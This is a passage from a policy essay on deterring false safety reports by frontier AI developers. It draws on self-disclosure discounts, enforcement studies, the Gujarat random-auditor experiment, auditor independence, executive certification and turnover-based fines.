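A discount can also be too large. If confessing removed the whole penalty, a developer could publish a false report, release its model a month early, collect the $50 million and then confess. The Environmental Protection Agency's self-disclosure policy deals with this problem quite well. The agency waives the punitive part of a penalty if a company finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, but it can still collect the money the company gained by breaking the rule. The NRC's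 leniency towards early corrections carries less of this risk, because it generally applies only before the agency has relied on the information.

For AI developers, the main difficulty may be the costs that a regulator cannot waive. Suppose admitting an error would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers, while staying silent carries a 10% chance of losing $201 million, an expected loss of about $20 million. The company will stay silent even if the state offers to cancel the whole fine in return for a confession.

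#### Errors the company does not know about

The argument fails for a company that does not know about its error. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledged this, giving the example of a firm that does not know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Similarly, a developer whose test tools crashed unnoticed would not know it had an error to report.

A discount can still encourage such a company to search for errors, but it has to be larger. Suppose an unnoticed error carries a 10% chance of a $100 million fine for negligence, or $10 million on average. If the company searches and finds the error, it has to confess or hide it, and hiding it could turn negligence into deceit. Searching makes financial sense only if the penalty for confessing is well below $10 million, because the company also has to pay for searches that find nothing. A regulator that wants companies to search for such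 errors therefore has good reason to set little or no penalty for confessing.

### What inspections and fines achieve

Studies of pollution and workplace safety mostly find that enforcement works. Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack's review of the environmental research, *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (2011), concluded that inspections and penalties reduce later violations at the company inspected or penalized and at others that hear about it.

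Shimshack and Michael Ward found one of the larger effects at American paper mills. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), they report that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly at mills that had not been fined. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. But the mills measured and reported their own discharges, so some of the improvement could have come from less honest reporting.

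Employers report injuries as well as discharges, but injuries are harder to hide. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared California workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with similar workplaces that had not been inspected. They found about 9% fewer injuries at the inspected workplaces.

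Inspections have less effect where most companies ignore them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, more frequent visits to polluting factories improved compliance only modestly, according to a project summary on the grant database Grantome. Officials had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up.

All of these studies measured pollution, violations or injuries. They suggest that companies respond to enforcement, but a company can respond to a penalty for bad test results by fixing the problem or hiding it. A second experiment in Gujarat measured both responses.

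### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The state can close a factory that breaks the rules, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates. These penalties are severe, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and officials hardly checked the reports.

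In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years. The researchers chose these factories' auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements earned more.

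Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at factories under the old rules. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

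Under the new rules, false reports that a pollutant was within its limit fell by about 80%. The same audit firms reported more honestly at factories under the new rules than at those that still hired them directly, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme readings. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

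Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say exactly how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The factories' response also depended on a regulator that was willing to act. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of them. Accurate audits would probably have changed much less if nobody had punished the factories for bad results.

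### Auditors for frontier AI

AI developers still largely choose who examines them. Brundage and colleagues argue that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, even where the fee does not depend on the result, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. They also propose a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the one that Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

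Gujarat's scheme would be harder to run for AI. It had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Financial auditors often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. A firm that audited only five frontier developers would earn at least 20% of its fees from one of them. Payment from a common fund would reduce this problem, since no developer could cut off the firm's fees.

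The repeat measurements would be easier to apply to AI. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the evaluations on a stored copy of the same model. This would expose invented scores and crashed tools. It would miss a dangerous ability that both teams failed to bring out, and it would catch omissions only if the second team could see a full list of the tests the developer had run.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, roughly the best of current practice, for frontier developers in general, and the second for the most advanced ones in the near term. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that assess models, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing. But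 they admit, against that interest, that audits cannot yet rule out serious deception. Because of this limit, penalties for lying will be necessary even where auditors are good.

### What penalties can make worse

Penalties, including those under SB 53, give lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Staff may also stop writing candid messages, since prosecutors used such messages in the Davis-Besse and Boeing cases. Without those messages, it would be harder for investigators to prove intent and for colleagues to learn about problems.

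Penalties may also discourage voluntary tests. Suppose an optional test costs $300,000 and has a 5% chance of revealing an ability that would delay the release by a month, which would cost the developer $50 million. On average the test costs the developer $2.8 million, while much of the benefit goes to other people. A law that punishes companies only for hiding what they know gives them another reason not to run the test. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring particular tests, or by treating a failure to run an obvious test as negligence.

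Outside researchers need a different kind of protection, because a developer could close their accounts or sue them for trying to break its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith safety research and audits, provided that auditors follow established practice. Without this condition, the safe harbour could also protect an auditor who approves a report without reading it.

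#### Signed certification

Another proposal is to make a senior executive sign the report. American law has required this for company accounts since 2002. A chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report faces up to 20 years in prison.

Requiring an executive to sign the report addresses a problem that arose at Davis-Besse, where knowledge was divided among different people. An executive who faces prison has a strong reason to ask who checked the report, and will probably demand signatures from subordinates. That could produce more careful work or only more paperwork. To convict the executive, prosecutors would still have to prove that she knew the report was false.

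The wording of the certificate therefore matters. A signer could defend "The model is acceptably safe" as a sincerely held opinion. But an auditor can check a factual statement, such as "The attached list contains every evaluation of this model's hacking ability since January", against the computer logs. If the developer ran ten tests and listed nine, that statement would be false.

#### Fines that grow with turnover

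Economists disagree about whether large companies should pay more for the same offence. Friedman (1981) argues in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* that the best punishment may be higher or lower than the damage. He writes that standard analysis seems to imply that the expected punishment should equal the damage, whoever caused it, but that this rule is only a special case.

The best argument for basing fines for inaccurate safety reports on turnover is that turnover roughly tracks what a developer gains from submitting one. A month's head start is worth more to a developer with 500 million users than to one with 50,000, so a fixed fine that deters the small company may be trivial for the large one.

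Larger fines also give lawyers a stronger reason to make reports vague. If a state raised its maximum fine from $1 million to $500 million without specifying what a report must contain, it might get fewer false statements only because developers stated fewer facts. The state would do better to first require developers to list their tests and results, and then raise the fine for errors in them.
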